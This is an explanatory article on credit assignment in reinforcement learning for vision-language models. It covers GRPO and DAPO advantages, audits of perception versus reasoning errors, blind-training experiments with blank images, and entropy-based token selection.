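# Credit assignment between seeing and reasoning in reinforcement learning for vision-language models

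## What does it mean to assign credit in a model that reasons about images?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and training makes the response more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong. To answer a question about an image, the model usually has to get facts from the picture, such as the height of a bar or the size of an angle, and draw a conclusion from them. The program checks only the conclusion. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response deserve the reward or penalty. For vision-language models, researchers mostly treat this as a question of separating seeing from reasoning. The problem is unsolved, and most of the evidence comes from 2025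 and 2026 papers on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

### From pixels to written words

Many of these studies start from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three components: a vision encoder, a small connecting network (the "merger") and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each square. The merger joins the vectors of four neighbouring squares end to end and projects the result to the length that the language model uses for a piece of text, which is 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. That projected vector is a visual token. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 visual tokens, by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark on long texts compressed into images. The newer Qwen3-VL uses larger squares, so the same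 image becomes 784 tokens. It keeps the same three components, but features from three depths of the encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

In Qwen2.5-VL, the visual tokens sit in the language model's input "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). An embedding is the vector that represents a piece of text, so the language model receives the image and the question in the same form.

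The model now writes its response one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every entry in a fixed vocabulary (about 152,000 entries in Qwen2.5-VL), a sampling procedure picks one, and that token joins the input for the next step. Each new token therefore depends on the image, the question and everything written so far. If the model misreads a bar in a chart and writes that it stands at 20, that "20" becomes part of the input to every later step, along with the image, which shows a different value.

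### A reward for the final answer

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, each token it writes is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program uses a fixed check to compute a reward, which the model receives at the end. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, list typical checks such as unit tests for code, an exact match with the known answer in mathematics, and enough overlap between a predicted image region and the correct one. For questions that a model answers in words, the program usually checks only whether the final answer matches the reference. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, define this reward as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

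So a response of several hundred tokens receives a single bit of reward. Marvin Minsky raised the difficulty this creates in 1961, observing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) still build on his phrasing in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define the problem as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a limited amount of experience. In their simplest example, an agent makes a series of choices, but only the first determines whether it gets the reward. The later choices also precede the reward, so a learner that sees only the whole sequence and its result cannot directly tell that they were irrelevant.

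There is a standard way to write down what the learner would like to know. Let $V(s)$ be the reward the model can expect on average from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the reward it can expect after taking action $a$ there. The advantage of the action is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

the amount by which that step raised or lowered the prospects of success. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, gives a more general version: the expected reward with the step as the model took it, minus the expected reward with some reference step taken from the same point, everything afterwards proceeding by the same rules. A different reference gives a different quantity, so "the credit of this step" is incomplete until one says compared with what. Measuring it directly also means going back to the same point and trying the alternative, many times over. Training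 on one reward per response does nothing of the kind.

### One number for every token

What it does instead is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only mathematics and which most of the work on images has taken over. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ responses. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Each response $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

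$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

that is, the reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Responses that beat the average get a positive number and the others a negative one. Every token in the response then receives that same number. There is no separate value for the token that reported a bar's height and the token that carried the one.

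For each token, the basic update to the model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid I, q, o_{i,<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to token $o_{i,t}$ when it has the image $I$, the question $q$ and its own earlier tokens as input. The gradient is the direction in which that token becomes more likely, and the advantage sets the sign and the strength of the push. Two safeguards surround this. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction (20% is a common setting), and a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the model near a reference copy of itself. Equal advantages do not produce equal changes, incidentally. A token that already had a probability of 99% barely moves in either direction, while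 one the model was unsure of moves a good deal.

GRPO deliberately simplifies its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward at every token, and uses this estimate of $V$ to give each token its own advantage. GRPO drops the critic, which roughly halves memory and compute, according to Wu and colleagues. *DeepSeekMath* also tested an intermediate version, in which a learned model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from the steps that end at or after it. This version beat the one with a single reward per response on two mathematics benchmarks, but it requires training a model to score steps.

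Zhang calls the uniform advantage "a crude approximation" but says it works for shorter responses. It looks less adequate when a text model writes more than 20,000 tokens on a hard competition problem. Responses about images tend to be much shorter, so assigning credit in them would be easy if length were the only difficulty. When Zhang and Liao sampled 12,800 responses to 100 image questions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the correct ones averaged 418 tokens and the incorrect ones 547.

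Many image studies use a variant of GRPO from *DAPO* (2025), work by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, among others, again on text-only mathematics. It drops the KL penalty and makes four changes:

- It lets the probability of a token rise further in one update than it may fall (28% against 20%), so that unlikely tokens have a chance to grow.
- It discards questions that every response in the group got right, or every response got wrong. In such a group all rewards equal the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing.
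- It counts every token in the group equally. The original GRPO first averages within each response, which gives tokens in long responses less weight.
- It phases in a penalty for overlong responses.

On a 2024 mathematics competition, these changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 30 points under plain GRPO to 50. Despite its name, the third change, "token-level loss", only affects how much weight each token carries in the average, and all tokens in a response still share one advantage. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on the DAPO recipe for image questions, and its main criticism of the standard methods is this uniformity.

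### Four answers to a chart question

Suppose a chart has two bars, 30 and 45 high, and the question is what they add up to. The model samples four responses.

| Response | Reading of the bars | Addition | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 and 45, right | right | 75 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 20 and 45, wrong | right | 65 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 30 and 45, right | wrong | 85 | 0 | −1 |
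| D | 20 and 45, wrong | wrong, but lands on the right total | 75 | 1 | +1 |

The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. (Some software divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation. The values are then ±0.87 and the argument is the same. Scoring wrong answers −1, as DAPO does, changes nothing at all, because the normalisation removes it.)

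The correct reading of the chart earns +1 in response A and −1 in C, while the misreading earns −1 in B and +1 in D. The rewards for each reading total zero, so the model learns nothing from this group about reading the chart, even though half its responses misread it. In response C, the model read the chart correctly, but training pushes it away from that reading because it then made an arithmetic mistake. This is the case that worries Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*

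The cancellation can be exact. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that when several responses in a group begin with identical words, GRPO treats the shared words as if their reward were the average over those responses. (The proof assumes DAPO's equal weighting of tokens and a single update per batch.) If A and C open with the same sentence, that sentence has an average reward of 0.5, equal to the group's average, so its advantage is zero. The same is true of the shared misreading in B and D. The result also means that GRPO assigns credit more finely than its formula suggests. If A and C had both succeeded while B and D had both failed, the correct reading would have received a clearly positive advantage. Sullivan and Koller found that such shared openings were common when they trained small text models on mathematics. But the averaging applies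 only to identical wording. If A writes "the left bar is 30" and C writes "30 for the first bar", each sentence keeps the advantage of its own response.

After the reading, the signals no longer cancel. When the model has read the chart correctly, the update makes a total of 75 more likely and 85 less likely, as it should. When the model has misread it, the update still makes 75 more likely, and it makes 65 less likely even though 65 is the correct sum of the misread values, 20 and 45. On this question, then, the update pushes the model towards writing 75 whatever it has just read off the chart.

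Invented numbers can illustrate what accurate credit would look like here. Suppose the model reads the bars correctly half the time, and reaches 75 in 90% of cases after a correct reading and in 10% of cases after the misreading. The expected reward before any reading is then 0.5. By the definition above, the correct reading has an advantage of +0.4 and the misreading −0.4, whichever response they occur in. In C, the reading would keep its +0.4 and the addition error would get −0.9. In B, the misreading would get most of the negative credit. This is the credit assignment one wants, and it differs greatly from the flat −1 that both responses get.

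Response D shows the limit of this kind of credit. The misreading would correctly receive −0.4, but the slip in the addition would receive +0.9, because it turned a likely failure into a success. Credit in this sense measures a step's influence on the reward, not whether the step was true or valid. In a worse version of D, the model misreads the bars as 35 and 40 and adds them correctly to get 75. The false reading then reliably leads to the right answer, so even perfect credit assignment would reward it. The fault in that case is in the reward, which depends only on the answer.

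GRPO can still improve reading over many groups, despite an unlucky one, if a correct reading leads to success more often than a misreading does. With the numbers above, and groups large enough for the averages to settle, the tokens of a correct reading would receive about +0.8 on average and those of the misreading about −0.8. If instead a correct reading led to 75 in 60% of cases and a misreading in 40%, the averages would shrink to +0.2 and −0.2, while each individual response would still receive roughly +1 or −1. Uniform credit is therefore noisy, and the noise obscures the signal more when the final answer depends less on what the model saw. In the four-response group, both readings succeed half the time, so there is no signal.

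### Where the image comes in

Credit goes only to the tokens of the response, so it is not divided between the image and the text. The image $I$ and the question appear in the update formula only to the right of the bar, among the things the model's probabilities depend on. The model did not choose the image or write the question or any of the 1,024 visual tokens, so the update has no probabilities to raise or lower for them.

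The update can still change how the model sees. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish temporal credit assignment, which concerns the actions in a sequence, from structural credit assignment, which concerns the individual parameters of a network. Once GRPO has fixed the advantage of the token "30", the gradient update adjusts every trainable parameter that contributed to that token's probability, including those that process the visual tokens and those in the vision encoder, unless the developers have frozen it. A model can therefore learn to see better from a reward on its answers. But this learning depends on the credit given to written tokens, so if the advantage of "30" has the wrong sign, the update also pushes the parameters that contributed to it in the wrong direction.

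"Credit across modalities" here means dividing credit between the steps of a response that draw on the image and the steps that draw on text. Perception steps report what the image shows, and reasoning steps draw conclusions from what the model has already reported. Wang and colleagues formalize the problem using this division. In their version, the state is the image, the question and the blocks of text so far, and each action is either a perception block or a reasoning block. They use "modality credit assignment" to mean finding out which of the two kinds caused a failure. They argue that this is a different task from checking the steps of a text-only proof. A reader can check a line of algebra against the line before it, but has to check "the left bar is 30" against the picture.

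The division is easy to draw in the chart example because each response first states the two heights and then adds them. Real responses can be harder to divide. For example, "The right bar is half as tall again as the left" combines a report and a calculation in one clause. A model may also write only "75", with any reading of the chart done inside the network, so the response contains no perception step for a method to credit.

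## Why do images make it harder to tell which step earned the reward?

A vision-language model processes an image in its internal activations, so even a step-by-step response shows only part of how it read the image. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang and colleagues observe that perception either stays in these activations or comes out mixed with the reasoning text. Researchers therefore have to infer what the model perceived before they can assign credit to perception.

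### A reading that leaves few traces

What a model has taken in and what it reports can be far apart. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces BedBench, a benchmark in which one task shows two opposite views of an object built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asks for the number of blocks of each colour. Humans got every count right for 93.3% of objects. The best of 16 models managed 7.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B 3.0%. The researchers then trained a probe, a small network that predicts the counts from the image vectors as they enter Qwen's language model. It got every count right for 65.0% of objects. (The comparison flatters the probe, which had 800 training examples of this one task. With the same 800 examples, and no change to the vision encoder, the language model itself rose to 68.6%.)

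A wrong count in a response does not show whether the encoder lost the information or the language model failed to use it. A right count does not guarantee that the model can use that information to answer other questions about the image. On objects whose colours it could count perfectly, the fine-tuned model correctly identified the most common colours 40.8% of the time from the images and 99.4% when given its own counts as text.

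Only a few of the tokens in a response report what the image shows. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, found that the model's predictions for most tokens hardly change when a mask hides much of the image. They argue that uniform credit causes "gradient dilution", in which the many other tokens overwhelm the few perceptual ones. The term is slightly misleading, because the "30" in a chart answer gets the same advantage whether 40 or 400 other tokens surround it. But the gradients from those other tokens affect many of the same parameters, with a sign that depends on the same reward. This adds noise to the update, and the chart reading contributes only a small part of it.

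### What the size of an image explains

Visual tokens receive no credit, so having more of them does not directly add candidates for credit, even though the 1,024 visual tokens of a single image hold about 3.7 million numbers.

An image's size affects credit assignment indirectly. A picture holds many details, but a question needs only a few of them, and the reward does not identify which ones. The model can also misread any detail the question needs. If an answer depends on seven details and the model reads each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all seven right only about 70% of the time. A response with six correct readings and one mistake will usually fail, and then all seven readings receive the same negative advantage.

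Misreadings also vary across responses, because a bar in a chart has one correct height and many incorrect ones. Eight responses may contain five different misreadings, each worded differently. The averaging that Sullivan and Koller found in GRPO depends on identical wording, so it helps little here.

Lyu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that one region of an image can support several plausible interpretations, each leading to its own coherent line of reasoning. They also argue that images make credit assignment more ambiguous by adding decision points and lengthening the chain of reasoning. They give this as motivation and do not measure it. The claim about length is doubtful, since responses about images tend to be shorter than responses to hard text problems.

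Much of this also applies to a forty-page contract, which has many details, few of them relevant, that a text model can misread. One difference is that the model can quote a clause word for word, and a program can check the quote against the contract. The height of a bar in a chart often isn't written anywhere in the input, so a program can't check the model's reading in the same way.

### A model with two stages

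A small calculation shows how much of the difficulty would arise in any task where a model first has to get the facts and then use them. Suppose the model reads the image correctly with probability $p$ and reasons correctly with probability $q$. If both steps go right, so does the answer. Otherwise the answer is right by luck with probability $g$. The expected reward is then

$$pq + (1-pq)\,g.$$

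After a correct reading, the answer is right with probability $q+(1-q)g$. After a misreading, it is right with probability $g$. Correct perception therefore raises the expected reward by

$$q+(1-q)g-g = q(1-g).$$

A response fails when at least one step goes wrong and luck does not rescue it, which happens with probability $(1-pq)(1-g)$. The probability that it fails and contains a misreading is $(1-p)(1-g)$. Dividing the second by the first gives

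$$P(\text{misreading}\mid\text{failure}) = \frac{1-p}{1-pq}.$$

With $p=0.7$ and $q=0.8$, 68% of failures (0.30/0.44) contain a perception error and 45% (0.20/0.44) contain a reasoning error. The figures add up to more than 100% because 14% of failures contain both.

The table keeps $p$ at 0.7 and varies the other parameters. Its last column gives the share of the variance in reward that comes from whether the reading was right, and the remaining variance is noise for judging perception.

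| Case | $q$ | $g$ | Gain in expected reward from a correct reading | Share of reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning, no lucky answers | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 55% |
| Good reasoning, four options | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 34% |
| Good reasoning, yes or no | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Weak reasoning, no lucky answers | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 17% |
| Weak reasoning, four options | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 8% |

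When a model reasons badly, many of its correct readings of the image go unrewarded, and when answers are easy to guess, many of its misreadings are rewarded. Both weaken the link between reading the image correctly and earning the reward. Guessing can remove the link altogether. In one control on BedBench, the right answer was always the third of five options, and Gemma4-31B scored 100% without any images by always picking it. In that case $g=1$, so reading the image correctly doesn't increase the expected reward.

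These formulas would hold just as well if the first step were recalling a theorem instead of reading an image. They are also symmetric in the two steps, since correct reasoning raises the expected reward by $p(1-g)$. Images affect the values that go into the formulas. An image with a lot to misread lowers $p$, and $g$ is high when the wording of a question reveals the answer.

The derivation assumes that a reading is right or wrong as a whole, that reasoning succeeds equally often after a correct reading and after a misreading, and that a lucky correct answer is equally likely whichever step failed. Real responses break these assumptions. *CogFlow* (2026) describes a geometry problem in which the model misread the coordinates of one point, and therefore two lines, but reached the right answer without luck by working from other points that it read correctly. *What MLLMs Learn about When they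 Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tests perception and reasoning separately on the same problems, and finds some where the model passes both tests but fails when it has to do both at once. The two-stage model does not account for such failures. The paper also finds that reinforcement learning tends to reduce perception and reasoning errors on the same problems, which suggests that the two kinds of error are not independent across a benchmark.

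### Where failures come from

Several groups have labelled wrong answers to estimate what share come from perception errors. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO and examined 200 of its errors on four benchmarks by hand. They attributed 67% to perception and the rest to faulty logic, arithmetic mistakes and final answers that did not match the reasoning.

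The match with the 68% above is a coincidence, since the values of $p$ and $q$ are invented. If an audit gives each failure one label, the perception share depends on how it labels failures that contain both kinds of error. At $p=0.7$ and $q=0.8$, the share is 68% if all of these count as perception errors and 55% if none do. The share also rises as reasoning improves. With $q=0.95$ it is 90% by the first count, although the model sees no worse than before, so a high share of perception errors can be a sign of good reasoning.

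Other audits also mostly find that perception errors dominate, but the share varies considerably. In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three annotators check a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL after RLVR. They found perception errors behind 78% of 50 failures on the benchmark MathVista and 76% of 25 on another, MathVerse. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) reports only 51.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista. Xiao and colleagues used only geometry questions from MathVista and a model already trained with RLVR, and either difference could help explain the gap. *MathOPEval* (2025) attributes 86% of errors to perception and 2% to reasoning, based on a manual check of 50 faulty outputs. Li and colleagues also found that perception errors dominate in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVerse, some isolated and some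 cascading through later steps. They don't report the sample size or who labelled the errors, so their breakdown is weaker evidence.

The largest audit is in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), where Claude Opus 5 labelled 8,573 failures by 24 models. It attributed 66% of the failures on images to perception. The cause depended strongly on the type of task and hardly at all on which model had failed. Claude worked from the question, the reference answer and the failed model's answer, which are limited evidence for judging what a picture shows.

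Perception is not always the main source of error. *Beyond Perception* (2025) reports that reasoning errors were the most common kind in a manual review of wrong answers to abstract visual puzzles. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) reports the opposite for other abstract puzzles. In one setting, 38 of 44 failures began with a misreading of the worked examples. When the researchers improved the perception stage, some of those failures became reasoning errors, so the misreading had been hiding a second fault, or at least a second point where the model could fail.

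Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, diagnose failures with controlled tests instead of reading the responses. If a model gives the wrong country for a building in a photograph, they ask it whether the picture shows that building, giving the correct name, and repeat the question with three false names as a control. If the model recognises the building, they ask the original question again with the name included. They warn against treating the resulting labels as causal ground truth or assuming that every error has a single source.

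Auditing only wrong answers also misses cases where the model misreads the image but still answers correctly. *Do You See Me* (2025) found perception errors in 29.0% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's correct responses. Xiao and colleagues provide the most useful numbers here because they checked both the model's reading of the image and its answer on the same 50 problems, before and after RLVR.

| Model | Right answers after a correct reading | Right answers after a misreading |
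|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 15 of 19 (79%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after | 23 of 23 (100%) | 5 of 27 (19%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 19 of 22 (86%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |

For the trained Qwen2.5-VL, the two-stage model gives $q\approx0.90$ and $g\approx0.58$. It fits the counts exactly, but this does not test the model, because it has three adjustable numbers for three independent proportions. Blind guessing among four options would give a $g$ of only 0.25, so "luck" here probably includes things like compensation from other details and clues in the question. After training, the benefit of a correct reading fell from 47 to 38 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL and rose from 66 to 81 in Qwen2-VL, but with 50 problems, neither change proves much. Still, 15 of the trained Qwen2.5-VL's 38 right answers contained a misreading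 that the annotators considered critical to the problem, and a reward for the final answer would have reinforced all 15.

### Why the model's uncertainty is a poor guide

In text-only training, there is a cheap way to decide which tokens deserve credit. At each position, one computes the entropy of the model's prediction,

$$H_t = -\sum_v P_t(v)\log P_t(v),$$

where $P_t(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $v$. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost sure of the next token and high when many continuations are plausible. High-entropy tokens often mark points where the reasoning could take a different course, and earlier work found that training on the top 20% alone can match or beat training on all of them.

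*Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this carries over to images. It compared training on all tokens, on the highest-entropy tokens and on a random selection, with three runs of each. On text-only competition mathematics, the average scores were 20.0 with all tokens, 21.4 with the top 20% by entropy and 16.4 with a random 20%. The corresponding averages on five visual benchmarks were 56.5, 56.2 and 56.0. Choosing tokens by entropy instead of at random therefore raised the average score by 5.0 points in text and 0.2 points with images.

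The image experiment shows that selecting tokens by entropy brought no clear benefit, but it is only weak evidence that doing so caused harm. Individual runs with all tokens scored between 56.4 and 56.8, which overlaps with the runs that used entropy. The experiment also left little room for any selection rule to show a benefit, since discarding a random 80% of the tokens lowered the score by only half a point. Images were also not the only difference between the text and image experiments, because the text models trained on 54,400 problems with responses of up to 10,240 tokens, while the image models trained on 2,100 problems with responses of up to 2,048 tokens.

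Jin and colleagues base their explanation on a more direct measurement of how far the model's prediction at each token moved when they added noise to the image. The 20% of tokens with the highest entropy included 59% of the 20% that moved most. Chance would give 20%, so entropy does find many image-dependent tokens, but it misses 41% of them. A token can depend on the image and still have low entropy. After "the left bar is", for example, a clear chart leaves the model in little doubt about the next number. The model can be less sure whether to continue with "so" or "therefore", although the choice makes no difference. In the paper's examples, selection by entropy alone picked up formatting commands and filler such as "we" and "follows".

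They then selected tokens using both entropy and sensitivity to the image. Over seven benchmarks, this scored 58.8, against 57.1 for training on all tokens and 56.5 for the top 20% by entropy. That fits their diagnosis, but 58.8 was the best of 15 settings they tried, and only seven of the 15 beat training on all tokens.

Confidence causes a further problem when the model is wrong. If it is so confident in a misreading that it writes the correct height only 2% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 15% chance of containing at least one correct reading. The other 85% of groups contain no correct reading to compare with the false one, and dividing up the reward differently cannot supply one.

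## How much of the training gain comes from the images?

When reinforcement learning raises a model's score on image questions, the model may be reading images better, reasoning better or guessing better. Blind training is a control that helps separate these explanations. Researchers remove the training images, or replace each one with a blank canvas, and keep the questions, reward, algorithm and number of steps the same. They then test the model with real images. Any improvement is called a blind gain, because the model achieved it without seeing the training images.

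A more common check is to remove the images at test time rather than during training. This shows whether a trained model uses images to answer, while blind training shows whether it needed them to improve. A model can improve without images and still need them to answer, just as a student who practises algebra without diagrams may get better at geometry problems but still need the diagram to solve one.

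### Geometry practice without the diagrams

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, ran both checks on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,288 problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tested it on 601 others. They froze the vision encoder, so training could change only the language model. During training, each problem came with its real diagram, a uniform gray canvas, no image, or a caption of the diagram that the untrained model had written without seeing the question. They ran each version three times.

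| Training condition | Gain with real test images | Gain with gray canvases at test | Gain with no test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | +23.8 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Captions | +17.1 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| No images | +13.7 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Gray canvases | +12.5 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

Gains are measured in percentage points over the untrained model's score under the same test condition (17.5%, 9.0% and 6.8%). When the test included real diagrams, training without images produced 57% of the normal gain, and training on gray canvases produced 52%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on gray canvases produced 78% of the normal gain (95% interval 64% to 92%), but that figure comes from a single pair of runs.

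The blind-trained models used the diagrams at test, since nearly all of the gain from blind training disappeared when the diagrams were removed. Training on questions without diagrams therefore made the models better at answering questions that had them.

Blind training can work because some responses still earn a reward. In the two-stage model above, a gray canvas sets the probability of a correct reading to zero, so the chance of a reward is $g$, the chance of reaching the right answer without one. The untrained model got 9% of the test questions right with a gray canvas. If every training problem had that same 9% chance, 38% of groups of five responses would contain at least one right answer, which would give GRPO something to reinforce. A plausible guess is that the rewarded responses tend to set up an equation, solve it and state a result, even though they invent the numbers. Those habits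 would then help at test, when a real diagram supplies the right numbers.

The 52% figure means that about half of the gain doesn't require images. A model trained with images might still learn the same habits partly by using them, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the normal gain such a model learned without using them.

*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) also tests blind training with the same small model and dataset, but finds no clear advantage for normal training over training on blank images, or even on images taken at random from other problems. In the experiment by Ye, Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, the worst normal run (39.8%) beat the best blind run (32.5%). I would put more weight on their result because it comes from three repeated runs, but in both experiments the model improved a good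 deal without seeing anything.

### The same physics problem in words and in pictures

If training improved a model's vision in particular, the benefit should be largest where the model has most to read from the image. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, built a benchmark that allows this comparison. It has 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions with the same answer:

- The first version is text only.
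- The second moves the structure of the problem, such as the wiring of a circuit, into a diagram and leaves the quantities in the text.
- The third puts the labels and quantities in the diagram as well.
- The fourth is a single image that contains the diagram and the problem statement in handwriting.

In May 2026, 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 (both since overtaken by newer models), averaged 49.2%, 46.1%, 38.7% and 35.8% on the four versions. The largest drop, 7.4 points, came when the quantities moved into the picture and the model had to match each one to the right object. High-school students who took a 200-problem subset scored 54.0% on the text version and 56.0% on the fully visual one, so the pictures don't make the problems harder for people. Some models didn't follow the average pattern. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 17.5 points higher on the second version than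 on plain text.

Xiang and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on about 8,000 other physics problems that GPT-5-mini had judged to need their images. One run used the real images, and the blind run replaced them with black images.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Text-only version | Fully visual version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| After normal training | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 |
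| After blind training | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 |

Training doubled the gap between the text and visual scores, whether or not the model was trained with images. Part of this increase is expected, because a model that solves twice as many problems, and loses the same proportion of them when they become visual, has twice the gap. Before training, the model's score on the visual version was 65% of its score on the text version. If normal training had kept that proportion, the gap would have been 6.5 points instead of 7.5. The result is therefore better evidence that training failed to improve vision than that it made vision worse. The blind run also scored higher on both versions, but its two-point lead is weak evidence that images hindered training, because each score has a sampling error of about one point.

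On other physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, normal training of the same model was clearly better than blind training. On two mathematics benchmarks, MathVerse and MMK12, blind training often achieved much of the gain from normal training, and sometimes all of it. These comparisons use the highest score each run reached, which overstates the performance of noisy runs.

Xiang and colleagues ran two further controls to find out where blind gains come from. In the first, they deleted increasing amounts of the training text. The 4-billion-parameter model's best blind gain on MathVerse was 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted and close to zero with all of it deleted. On MMK12, it fell from 19.0 points to less than one. Deleting only the answer options noticeably reduced the gains in mathematics, while no single kind of text accounted for the gains in physics. In the second control,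 they varied the masking rate of the training images from 10% to 90%. The gains stayed positive and did not rise or fall steadily with the rate, so they are unlikely to be specific to all-black images.

### Is this a failure of credit assignment?

Blind gains are not good evidence of a credit-assignment failure. Xiang and colleagues call them one because the reward does not identify where an answer came from, which is true. But a black image offers no correct reading to credit, and even a method with perfect credit assignment, which rewarded exactly the sound reasoning steps, would produce blind gains. Evidence of misplaced credit has to come from normal training, such as the misreadings that Xiao and colleagues found in responses with right answers.

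One simpler explanation for the gains is that the model only learned to state its answer in a form the checking program can find. This explains some of the gain from training without images, but not most of it. In the Geometry3K experiment, the untrained model gave no extractable answer to 104 of the 601 test questions, and these account for about a third of the gain from gray canvases. On the other 497 questions, gray canvases still recovered 51% of the normal gain. Xiang and colleagues also measured how much the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL improved after it was already following the required format 90% of the time. On MMK12 it gained another 21.2 points with images and 19.1 without. On MathVerse the figures were 9.6 and 3.9.

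Another possibility is that training brings out skills the model already has. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts earlier findings that Qwen's mathematics models improve substantially even when the rewards are random or wrong, which some researchers attribute to test problems memorised in pretraining. The blind-training experiments above all used Qwen models, so this explanation is hard to exclude. A useful test would be to repeat the blind training with random rewards. If the model improved as much as it does with correct rewards, it would not be learning from its successes. Removing the question as well as the image doesn't settle the matter, because the model then almost never answers correctly and so has little to learn from.

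The third explanation is general practice in solving problems. Xiang and colleagues themselves attribute most of the physics gain to things like choosing the right law and handling equations, which help in all four versions of a problem. Training on text alone gives this reading a good deal of support:

- *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, describes reinforcement learning on text only. Scores on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, rose by 5 points to 70%.
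- The model in *X-Reasoner* (2025) also learned from text alone, and kept its advantage on image benchmarks after the researchers removed the questions that models could answer without the image.
- In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), text-only training beat training on real audio and video for questions about audio and video.

If blind training had mainly taught the model to guess answers from the wording, the model should also have improved a lot on Geometry3K test questions without diagrams. But it gained just 1.4 points when gray canvases replaced the diagrams in both training and testing. The other 11 points appeared only when the model could see diagrams at test time. This pattern looks much more like practice, or like training drawing out skills the model already had, than like a shortcut.

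Credit assignment may still help explain why real images don't add more than they do. But uniform credit can't be the whole obstacle, because Ye, Jiang and colleagues used the same algorithm to teach a model to find and read points in a plot, once they used tasks it couldn't answer without looking.

### Taking the images away at test

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme result in *Thinking with Deltas*, a paper mainly about a training method that uses masked and noisy images. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on ViRL39K, a large mixed collection of image questions, with the images included, and removed the images only at test. The averages over six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, were as follows:

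| Training algorithm | Real images | Black or white images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| DAPO | 55.8% | 55.4% | 56.3% |

(The published table gives 34.1% for GRPO on MathVista without images. The difference printed beside it and the average both imply 62.0%.)

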